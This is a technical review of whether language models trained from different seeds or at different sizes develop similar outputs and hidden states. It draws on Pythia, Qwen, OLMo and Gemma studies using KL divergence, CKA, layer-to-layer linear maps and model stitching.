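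Runs with equal accuracy still disagree on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak is an artefact of all runs choosing the same wrong default answers.

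They also conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds, but their evidence is about what information the hidden states contain, not how they are arranged. For each run they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a weighted mix of all the layers' hidden states. Probes for seven properties did about equally well on models of the same size trained with different seeds. But each run has its own probes, so two runs could get the same score while storing a property along unrelated directions. The runs could also differ in anything the probes don't test.

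The probe results also look very similar across sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the sizes' training curves. But each curve joins the results for all seven properties, and most of these results rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then level off. Curves with this shape would correlate strongly even if the models differed in many other ways.

At the end of training, models above and below 100M parameters encode grammatical properties about equally efficiently, measured by how few bits a probe needs to describe the correct labels. For more semantic properties, such as sentiment and the type of a named entity, the larger models do better by 5 to 10 percentage points. This fits the idea that small models' representations are coarser versions of those in larger models, although tests of seven broad properties can't show which finer distinctions the small models lack.

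### One attention pattern compared across seeds and sizes

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared runs within and between model sizes on one simple behaviour, attention to the previous token. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14M to 410M, measured the share of its attention that each head gives to that token, and followed the highest share in each run over 16 checkpoints.

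This attention pattern emerged at around step 1,000 in every size. The curves of two seeds of the same size correlated most strongly. Between sizes, the correlation was higher when the models compared were larger, as expected if models converge with size. But each curve has only one number per checkpoint, and most checkpoints fall in the first thousand steps. Larger models' curves also rose more steeply and peaked higher, so the same amount of noise would lower their correlations less.

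The position of these heads varied much more between seeds than when they appeared. If the layer that performs a particular function varies between training runs of same-sized models, a shift of a layer or two between sizes may not be caused by size.

No published study appears to report CKA or nearest-neighbour scores between the PolyPythias seeds at several sizes, although the models are public and small enough to run with little compute. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar test at a single size. It computed CKA between every two layers within each run, and the resulting patterns had a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds. However, it did not directly compare hidden states from different runs. Two runs could both have a distinct first layer and middle layers that resemble one another, yet still arrange their inputs differently in every layer.

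### Outputs converge, diverge and partly reconverge

For outputs, repeated runs do show an effect of size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. For a context $x$ and two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

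$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta'})=\sum_{s}p_\theta(s\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s\mid x)}{p_{\theta'}(s\mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $s$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the runs assign identical probabilities, and it grows as they disagree. Their measure of convergence is the negative of this divergence, averaged over pairs of seeds and over contexts from 4,662 tokens of held-out Pile text. Its course has four phases, with approximate boundaries:

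| Phase | Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Agreement between seeds | What the models output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0–16 | 34 million | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16–256 | 0.5 billion | Rises quickly | Overall token frequencies, with little regard to context |
| Sharp divergence | 256–2,000 | 4 billion | Falls quickly | Predictions that begin to use context |
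| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | 300 billion | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | Predictions that make more use of distant context |

The divergence phase is surprising because every model's loss keeps falling during it, so the runs are getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from one another. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two contexts and two possible next tokens, and in each context one of the tokens has a true probability of 0.9. Two models that ignore context and give each token a probability of 0.5 agree with each other, and each has a divergence of 0.37 from the truth. If one model then learns the probabilities for the first context and the other learns those for the second, each model's average divergence from the truth halves to 0.18, but the divergence between the models rises from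 0 to 0.44. It returns to 0 once both models have learned both contexts.

The example also suggests why size could matter. A model with room for both contexts eventually learns both, whatever the order, but if it has room for only one, it may keep whichever its seed favoured. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models reconverged faster after step 2,000. The distance between the smallest models mostly stopped changing, and they ended training about as far apart as they had started.

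Two details make this effect of size more credible. The five seeds used were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and van der Wal and colleagues had identified seed 3 at 410M as an outlier. That run is in four of the ten pairs at its size, which should make the 410M runs look less alike, yet runs of larger models still tend to be more alike. Learning rates also can't explain the whole effect, because the three smallest sizes share the same learning rate and a regression still estimated different levels of convergence for them. The gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training, called warm-up, could still have shaped the early phases.

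All the models have at most 410M parameters, so the trend may stop or reverse above that size. Agreement on multiple-choice answers in PolyPythias, measured by kappa, also stayed flat after step 10,000, without a similar recovery. The two measures can show different patterns because kappa depends only on which option each model ranks highest. If two runs give the best two options 51% and 49%, a tiny change in probability can reverse the answer.

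Agreement between seeds also varied by token. Runs with different seeds converged well on frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and pronouns, but on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they had begun. This is hard to reconcile with the pure quantization model, in which runs of one size learn the same skills. It fits a looser version in which runs share the common skills and the seed influences which rarer ones a model learns.

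### Similar outputs do not guarantee similar hidden states

These four phases describe only outputs, and the early ones show that similar outputs don't require similar hidden states. At step 0, all seeds give nearly equal probability to every token, so their outputs agree closely even though their weights are unrelated. Around step 256, they agree because they reproduce token frequencies, which depends very little on the hidden states. The later reconvergence is more likely to involve the hidden states, since the models use context by then, but this is an inference.

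Theory gives only weak support for that inference. Nielsen and colleagues had already shown that two models can have nearly zero divergence and very different final hidden states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, ask what does guarantee similarity, and answer with the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ be the two models' lists of logits for context $x$, each shifted to average zero. The squared logit distance is

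$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

If the logit distance between two models is small enough, their final hidden states must be close to linear transformations of each other. The logit distance gives full weight to tokens that have very low probability under both models, while divergence almost ignores them.

A small divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some floor $\tau$:

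$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence between the models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. For a divergence of 0.1, the bound on the squared logit distance is then at best about 2.3 million, which is too loose to usefully restrict the hidden states. The 2026 paper also found the problem in experiments with image models, where students trained to match a teacher's probabilities preserved less of the teacher's linear structure than students trained to match its logits.

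Models of the same size trained from different seeds have equal widths, as these theorems require. Anyone could therefore use the released PolyPythias models to compute the logit distance between runs of the same size and test whether it shrinks as size increases. If it does, the evidence would come closer to showing that hidden states become more similar with scale, though only in the last layer.

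### Similar hidden states do not guarantee similar behaviour

The opposite inference, from representations to behaviour, can also fail. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and training sentences nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket still open. They trained models at five widths from 16 to 256, with three seeds per width, which is a clean design for testing convergence with size, though on a very simple task.

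The comparison used the vectors that the second attention layer matches against each other to find the open bracket. These vectors encode nesting depth, so they should strongly affect the answer. Their similarity between seeds, measured by CKA, rose with width. The models solved the task almost perfectly on familiar kinds of sentences. But on sentences with deeper nesting than in training, two seeds made the same prediction less often as width increased.

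Friedman and colleagues may have compared the wrong component, which would explain part of their negative result. During training, the similarity of the second layer's MLP outputs tracked prediction similarity more closely. Other similarity measures also gave different results from CKA. These findings weaken the negative result, but they also show how hard it is to choose a component. The one that seemed most relevant was a poor guide to behaviour even in a two-layer model with a known algorithm, and in a 36-layer language model nobody knows in advance which one to choose. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which also uses CKA to compare small transformers trained from different seeds, notes that the score does not identify which features the models share.

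The result also shows why the choice of test inputs matters. Two large models may agree on ordinary text because the training data determine the answer there, and differ on unusual text, where the data constrain the answer less. A similarity score computed on Pile text measures similarity only on ordinary text.

### Larger Pythia models settle earlier

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70M to 2.8B parameters, with each model's final version. At each checkpoint, they used linear CKA to compare the updates that each layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream with the same layer's updates at the end of training. A score near 1 means that the layer already arranges the inputs roughly as it does in the final model.

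| | 70M and 160M | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention updates, CKA with the final state at 20% of training | About 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MLP updates, CKA with the final state at 20% of training | About 0.5 | 0.8 |

The larger models also approached their final state more smoothly. At every size, early layers settled before late ones. The larger models reached higher averages because more of their late layers settled early in training, while many layers of the small models kept changing until near the end of training.

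Diehl Martinez and colleagues connect this to how fully each layer uses its dimensions. They looked at the weight matrix through which attention or the MLP writes to the residual stream. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. If $p_k$ is each singular value's share of their sum, and the layer's internal vector has $H$ entries, the proportional effective rank is

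$$\mathrm{PER}=\frac{1}{H}\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right)$$

PER ranges from $1/H$, when one direction dominates completely, to 1, when all $H$ directions have equal strength. Larger models had slightly higher values, which stabilised early in training, while the smaller models' values kept falling.

Layers with a high effective rank also tended to settle early, but the strength of this link varied with the model and the component. For attention weights, the correlation was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For MLP weights, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. The correlation of 1.00 comes from only six layers, each classified as yes or no by a chosen threshold. The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, so it doesn't show that raising the effective rank would make a layer settle sooner.

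The learning rate is another possible explanation. Smaller Pythia models had higher peak learning rates, and larger steps keep a model's weights changing for longer. In PolyPythias, the directions that probes rely on turned less between checkpoints as the learning rate declined. Separating the effect of learning rate from that of size would require training models of at least two sizes with the same learning rate. Because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, an early high score could also mean that a few dominant directions settle first while many lower-variance ones are still changing.

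Early settling is compatible with both convergence and divergence between large models. Two 2.8B runs could both stop changing at 20% of training with different representations. Even if they were identical at that point, they could still separate later. If each run's final state has a CKA of 0.8 with that shared state, the triangle inequality for CKA allows the two final states to have a CKA as low as 0.28 with each other.

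At step 30,000, a 2.8B model is already close to its final form, but a 70M model is not. Any change in their similarity after that step would come mostly from the small model, and a comparison made before that step could understate how alike the finished models are.

### Comparing sizes at equal loss

All the comparisons between sizes so far match the models by training step or take them at the end of training, when the larger model also predicts text better. Matching the models by loss removes this difference, so the comparison tests whether a large model differs from a small one that predicts text equally well.

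For outputs, the answer in the OPT family is mostly no. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared intermediate checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125M to 175B parameters, at equal perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss. Matching checkpoints by training step would have worked poorly, because batch sizes differ so much that step 70,000 is 12% of the way through training for the 125M model and 93% for the 30B model.

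At equal perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions for the same tokens in a sample of about 102,000, and had similar accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks when given two worked examples. The order of learning was also similar. Predictions that had stopped changing in the 1.3B model after a tenth of training, mostly for function words and punctuation, had also stopped changing in larger models. Many predictions that had stopped changing in the 175B model were still improving in the smaller ones. This is what the coarser-version account would predict for outputs, since it holds that a large model learns what a small one learns and more.

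Xia and colleagues found exceptions in text they generated by choosing words that were likely under the 125M model but not under the 30B model. The text was grammatical but implausible, such as a cheerful opening followed by bad news. All the models first learned to assign it a higher probability. The larger models later lowered that probability, but the 125M model did not. Models with equal overall perplexity therefore behaved differently on this text, which shows that sizes can differ systematically even when their average loss is equal.

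No published study appears to have made the same comparison for hidden states, but researchers could do so with Pythia. They could find the checkpoint at which the 12B model first matches the final loss of the 410M model, then compute the CKA between that checkpoint and the finished 410M model. They would also need the CKA between the two finished models and between two 410M seeds. Suppose the CKA were 0.60 for the finished models, 0.80 for the loss-matched pair and 0.82 for the two seeds. Nearly all of the dissimilarity between the finished models, beyond the difference between seeds, would then be due to the larger model's better predictions. If the loss-matched pair also had a CKA of 0.60, size itself would be the likelier cause.

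Matching models by loss introduces other differences between them. The large model reaches the target after training on much less text, so it may lack rare facts that the small model has seen. Its learning rate is also still high, and some of its layers may not yet have settled. The smallest models get worse late in training, a decline known as saturation. A single loss value could therefore match two checkpoints of the same small model, one from before the decline and one from during it.

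## Which layers of a large model a small model matches

The early-layers and stretched-computation accounts place the counterpart of a small model's layer at different depths in a large model. Testing them requires comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another model of clearly different depth. The Pythia heatmaps are too blurred to test the accounts, because a middle layer of one model resembled many middle layers of the other.

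### Every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B mapped to every layer of 14B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran the most direct test. They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the large model's hidden state from the small model's. The fitting took 80 GPU-days. They scored each map by its relative prediction error,

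$$e_{lm}=\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B}-f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert_2}$$

where $h_m^{1.5B}$ is the small model's hidden state at layer $m$, $h_l^{14B}$ is the large model's at layer $l$, and $f_{lm}$ is the map between them. An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and always predicting a vector of zeros would give an error of 1.

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the large model used its extra layers for new computation, the small model's hidden states would predict those layers poorly. Only about 28 of the 48 layers would then be predictable. The two accounts also differ on where the best matches should fall:

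| Layer of the 1.5B model | Best match in the 14B model, early-layers account | Best match, stretched-computation account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 14 | 14 | 24 |
| 21 | 21 | 36 |
| 28 | 28, or near the end | 48 |

The last row is the least informative, because a match between the two final layers would not refute either account.

The errors in the resulting heatmap were lowest along a diagonal, where the two models' layers were at about the same relative depth. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but Csordás and colleagues considered the diagonal clear. They concluded that the 14B model is more likely a stretched-out version of the 1.5B model than one that does entirely new computations.

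### How much the diagonal shows

The fairest way to read such a heatmap is to fix one layer of the large model and find the small-model layer that predicts it best. All 28 maps then have the same target and the same number of inputs. Fixing a small-model layer and finding the large-model layer it predicts best is biased towards layers that are easy to predict from anything. For example, if the average hidden state at some layer accounts for 90% of the typical squared length, a map that ignores the text and always outputs that average would have an error of only about 0.32.

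The heatmap would show some kind of diagonal even if the models' middle layers did different things. Both models start from the token and end with a prediction, so their first layers should match, and so should their last. In between, hidden states change gradually. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the hidden states of neighbouring layers often have a cosine similarity close to 1. Two models that move gradually between similar endpoints will tend to match in order, but the matches don't have to form a straight line. The layers could match one-to-one for a while, with each small-model layer matching several large-model layers only later, and the heatmap comes without a statistical test that would distinguish these shapes.

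Accurate prediction is even weaker evidence that two models compute in the same way. A good linear map shows only that the small model's hidden state contains the information being predicted. One model might use the nearby word "river" to determine that "bank" means a riverbank, while another uses the topic of the whole paragraph. If both then store the result along some direction, a linear map will connect them.

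A close linear fit between two models' layers may not mean that the layers share a function. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that linear maps between middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B fitted their training data to machine precision, but text generated from the mapped hidden states through the target model's output layer answered none of 100 test questions correctly. Only maps near the end of the models worked. The test may be unfair to the maps, though, because the output layer seldom works on middle layers even in its own model. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) found that applying the output layer to middle layers gives the model's own final prediction only about 3 to 10% of the time.

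Csordás and colleagues say that reliable results require independently trained models, not a small model trained to imitate the large one (distillation). They describe the two Qwen models as independently trained but cite no source. If one model had been trained on the other's outputs or initialized with its weights, copying could explain part of the diagonal. They also acknowledge that one pair of models is too few and call for tests on deeper models.

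### Layer pairs chosen by SVCCA

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide three more comparisons as a by-product of their method in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They needed to connect one layer from each of two models with a linear map, so they picked a layer of the smaller model arbitrarily and then chose the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score with it on a small sample of tokens.

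| Pair | Layer of the smaller model | Layer selected in the larger model | Prediction, early-layers account | Prediction, stretched-computation account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 4 of 12 (0.33) | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 10 of 24 (0.42) | 6 | 12 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 (0.77) | 33 of 42 (0.79) | 20 | 32 |

The numbers in parentheses are relative depths, calculated on the assumption that layer numbering starts at zero. Chen and colleagues record the hidden state before the numbered layer runs, so "layer 3" would mean that three layers have run.

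The Gemma pair fits the stretched-computation account almost exactly. The GPT-2 pair is closer to that account than to the early-layers account, but the Pythia match is one layer from the early-layers prediction and two from the stretched-computation prediction. Equal relative depth is therefore only an approximate rule, at least for small models.

These pairs don't show how approximate it is. Neighbouring layers may have nearly equal SVCCA scores, so a different sample of tokens could move the best match by a layer or two. A different training seed could also move it, since Trott found that the layer where a given attention pattern appears varies between runs of the same size. Researchers could measure this error by comparing Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same number of layers, so a difference in depth couldn't explain any departure from a same-layer match.

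*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also pairs the layers of small and large models by relative depth, but it chooses this pairing in advance, so the choice is not further evidence for the rule.

### Replications across 24 models

The broadest replication is *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025), which compared all pairs of 24 open models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on 2,048 web texts and scored every pair of layers by mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$. The score expected by chance is about 0.005.

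The most similar layers fell near equal relative depth in every pair. This is good evidence for stretching, although most pairs combine models from different families. The diagonal pattern became weak when one model read English books and the other read German translations.

Wolfram and Schein also tested the diagonal statistically, but their test can't separate the two accounts. For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n\ge m$, they counted layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one as "on the diagonal" if

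$$j\le i\le j+n-m$$

They then compared the average similarity inside and outside this band, resampling the table of scores in blocks of five by five layers because neighbouring layers are alike. Similarity was higher inside the band for every pair, with no p-value above 0.005. But the band is wide when the models differ in depth. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the band for Mistral's layer 16 runs from layer 16 to layer 64 of Llama. It includes both layer 16, where the early-layers account predicts a match, and layer 40, where the stretched-computation account predicts one. The test therefore shows that layers correspond in order, while the evidence for stretching is where the best matches fall within the band.

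In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned to reconstruct each layer of one model from a weighted mix of all the layers of another, for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. Much of the weight fell on a band of neighbouring layers near the same relative depth. When the models had different numbers of layers, the middle of the band deviated from equal relative depth. Keeping only the highest-weighted layer made the reconstructions substantially worse. That doesn't prove that several layers of one model together do what one layer does in the other, because mixing similar layers can also improve a reconstruction by averaging out noise.

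### Landmarks within the Qwen and Llama families

Another approach is to find a recognisable event in each model and check whether it happens at the same layer number or the same relative depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measures the cosine similarity between what each layer adds and the hidden state it adds to. A negative value suggests that the layer erases existing content, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens that content. In Qwen 2.5 models, the value changes from negative to positive somewhat past the middle layer.

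| Instruction-tuned model | Layers | Sign change, everyday text completion | Sign change, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | Layer 17 (0.61) | Layer 21 (0.75) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | Layer 18 (0.64) | Layer 21 (0.75) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 28 (0.58) | Layer 33 (0.69) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | Layer 44 (0.69) | Layer 47 (0.73) |

As models grow, the change moves from layer 17 or 21 to layer 44 or 47, while its relative depth stays roughly the same. Under the early-layers account, it would stay near layer 17 or 21. The 1.5B and 7B models in the first two rows have the same number of layers, and the change occurs at almost the same layer in both, although the 7B model has nearly five times as many parameters. The position of the change seems to depend on the number of layers rather than the number of parameters.

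Csordás and colleagues found a similar change in Llama 3.1. They skipped one layer for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this altered the later layers' updates for the tokens that followed. In the 8B, 70B and 405B models, skipping a layer had a large effect in roughly the first half of the model and little effect in the second. Both results show where a change occurs within each model, but they don't show that the models represent the same things as one another before and after it.

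### Most of the stretching is in the middle

Wolfram and Schein noticed that the correspondence between layers is stretched unevenly when two models differ greatly in depth. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B matched almost one-to-one, while Llama's middle layers matched far fewer layers in Mistral. They estimate that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one-to-one in such comparisons. If the first 15 layers of these two models match this way, Mistral's other 17 layers have to cover Llama's other 65, or nearly four each. Uniform stretching would give 2.5 Llama layers per Mistral layer.

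This fits a mixture of the two accounts. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size must parse their input, and that the middle layers do more abstract work, which a small model can do in fewer layers.

Lombardo and colleagues looked for the same unevenness in four models each from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. At every layer, they fitted a correction that lets the output layer produce a prediction from the hidden state, and identified the directions on which the correction acts most strongly. They then measured how much these directions change from one layer to the next. The directions change quickly in the first phase, stay fairly stable through a long middle phase, and change again in the last phase. If deeper models were evenly stretched versions of shallower ones, all three phases would lengthen in proportion.

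| Phase | Average share of a model's layers | Growth per 10 added layers, Qwen2.5 | Growth per 10 added layers, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 20% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Middle | 59% | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Closing | 21% | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the opening and closing phases stay roughly constant while the middle expands. This describes Qwen2.5 well, but in OLMo2 the opening and middle phases grow about as fast as they would if the whole model stretched evenly, and only the closing phase clearly grows more slowly. The boundaries are also uncertain by one to three layers, and the method always places one boundary in each half of the model, so it would report three phases whether or not they exist.

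Another measurement by Hu and colleagues supports a fixed closing phase in Qwen. They read a prediction directly from each layer and found the layer where its divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum. On everyday text, this happened 6, 2, 7 and 3 layers before the end in the 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B models. This distance from the end doesn't grow with model depth, though they warn that the measure is somewhat unstable.

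A short fixed opening would also explain why two of the SVCCA matches fell short of equal relative depth. Suppose the first two layers correspond one-to-one and all later layers stretch evenly. Layer $x$ of a model with $L_s$ layers then matches layer

$$y=2+(x-2)\,\frac{L_b-2}{L_s-2}$$

of a model with $L_b$ layers. This gives 4.5 for the Pythia pair, 10.8 for GPT-2 and 32 for Gemma, compared with the selected layers 4, 10 and 33. Three points can't establish such a rule, and the length of the opening is far from settled. An opening of 15 layers, as in the comparison of Llama and Mistral, is impossible in GPT-2 small, which has only 12.

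### Finer steps or more averaging

Even where stretching holds, the large model may not be dividing the small model's steps into smaller ones. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data. The first and last layers turn it by large angles in models of every depth. The middle layers turn it less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is further evidence against the early-layers account, because the early updates would not have to shrink if deep models kept the shallow models' layers and added new ones on top.

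Shrinking updates are consistent with two kinds of computation. The layers could follow a smooth path, which a deeper model divides into finer steps. Or each layer could make its own noisy attempt at the same overall change, with a deeper model averaging more attempts. The stretched-computation account describes only the first kind, but both would produce a diagonal, because in either case a hidden state halfway through the small model would resemble one halfway through the large model.

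The two possibilities imply different rates at which the loss falls with depth. With averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of order $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as $1/\ell$. With a smooth path, each step has an error of order $1/\ell^2$, the sum is typically of order $\ell^{-3/2}$, and this part of the loss falls as $1/\ell^3$.

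Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent from about 200 training results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. They found 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging. Successive updates in Pythia also point in nearly unrelated directions, whereas they should be similar along a smooth path. This evidence isn't decisive, because a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 in small artificial networks when training was incomplete, and Liu and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms.

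They are also consistent with a weaker form of the stretched-computation account, in which layers form groups with different functions and a deeper model has more layers in each group. The groups would then come in the same order at every size, even if the layers within a group do not take successive steps.

### Computations without a counterpart

Large models can still perform computations that smaller ones do not. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked how four sizes of OLMo-2 answered questions comparing two entities over the course of training. All four first relied on shortcuts, such as how frequent an entity is or where it appears in the question. The 13B and 32B models later learned to use the values being compared, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

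Large models can also organise their layers differently from smaller models in the same family. In most of the models that Csordás and colleagues examined, early layers build on what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently, and the model starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40. Qwen 3 8B and 14B don't show this pattern, so a stretched version of either would not behave like the 32B model.

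*Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It found similar representations at similar relative depths, with stronger similarity between the larger models. But predictions read from the early layers of the smaller models tended to repeat the input token, while those from the larger models did not. The researchers were unsure whether this difference comes from the models or from the method used to read the predictions. If these are the Llama models that share a parent, some of the similarity may be inherited from it.

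A map between layers could easily miss a computation like the entity comparison in OLMo-2, because that computation matters for only a few tokens and would barely affect an error averaged over ordinary text. A better test would be to fit maps from OLMo-2 7B to 13B and measure their error only on comparison questions. If the error rises at particular layers of the 13B model, the 7B model lacks a counterpart to those layers.

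## Carrying features from a small model to a large one with a linear map

Even when a linear map predicts a large model's hidden states from a small model's, the large model may be unable to use the predicted states. A stricter test inserts the mapped hidden state, or a direction found in the small model, into the large model and measures the effect. Chen and colleagues ran the most complete set of these tests within families, on the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 pairs whose layers they had matched by SVCCA.

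### Two maps trained together

Call the small model A and the large one B, with widths $d_A$ and $d_B$, and write their hidden states for the same token as rows $h_A$ and $h_B$. Chen and colleagues fit one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A)=h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(h_B)=h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

The matrix $P_\uparrow$ has $d_A$ rows and $d_B$ columns, and $P_\downarrow$ has the opposite shape. They train both maps at once on web text to minimise

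$$\lVert T_\uparrow(h_A)-h_B\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow(h_B)-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A))-h_A\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))-h_B\rVert^2$$

where each term is averaged over the vector's entries. The first two terms reward each map for predicting the other model's hidden state. The terms with $\alpha$, which they set to 1, are an inversion penalty that rewards the maps for undoing each other. Training the maps on next-token loss would match the test more directly, but it would mean computing gradients through the later layers of both models, which is far more expensive.

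Chen and colleagues test the maps by stitching the models together. They run the early layers of one model, map the hidden states, and run the later layers of the other model on the result. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small, up and back | Large, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
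| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The fair comparison is with the intact model that makes the final prediction. Pythia-70M stitched into Pythia-160M has a loss of 3.99 (perplexity 54), compared with 3.14 (perplexity 23) for the intact 160M model. The stitched model works, but much less well than the intact one.

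Chen and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes trained on the same data share features, and that the smaller model limits how well the stitched model predicts. The GPT-2 pair is consistent with this, since the stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost exactly that of GPT-2 small. In the other two pairs, the stitched model predicts worse than the small model does alone, so the mismatch between the models must also raise the loss. The same effect appears when stitching from large to small. Pythia-70M's loss rises from 3.60 to 4.21 when it receives hidden states from the 160M model, although those states should contain at least as much information as its own.

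If the small model's features are a coarser version of the large model's, mapping from small to large should lose more than mapping from large to small. In the Gemma pair, the added loss is much higher going up (0.92) than going down (0.21), while in GPT-2 the two are nearly equal (0.31 and 0.28). Gemma is also the pair with the largest difference in parameters, which fits this account, but the narrower model's hidden states are easier to predict whether or not the account is correct.

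### Width explains little of the loss

A linear map from a model of width $d_A$ can reach at most $d_A$ dimensions of the larger model's space. Mapped hidden states from Pythia-70M therefore vary in only 512 of the 160M model's 768 dimensions. The round trips in the last two columns help show how much is lost as a result.

Mapping the small model's hidden states into the large model's space and back loses almost no information, but this is weak evidence of similarity. Even a random matrix can embed 512 dimensions in 768 without loss, and the inversion penalty favors maps that do this.

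Mapping the large model's hidden states down and back is more informative, because all the information has to pass through 512 numbers. This raises the 160M model's loss by 0.15, whereas starting from the 70M model's own hidden states raises it by 0.85. The increases are 0.04 and 0.31 for GPT-2, and 0.30 and 0.92 for Gemma. Both routes end with the same map up and reach the same dimensions, so most of the larger increase must come from what the small model's hidden states contain. Mapping down and back can raise the loss less because the map down can store extra details of the large model's state along directions where the small model's own states hardly vary.

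A comparison in the Qwen3 family supports this. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) fitted maps between Qwen3-1.7B and two larger models, 8B and 30B-A3B. 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The table gives the share of variance in the larger model's hidden states that each method explained, with every state scaled to unit length.

| Prediction of the larger model's hidden states | 8B | 30B-A3B |
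|---|---|---|
| Linear map from the 1.7B model | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Linear map plus a small neural network, from the 1.7B model | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Larger model's own states, mapped down and back | 0.58 | 0.69 |

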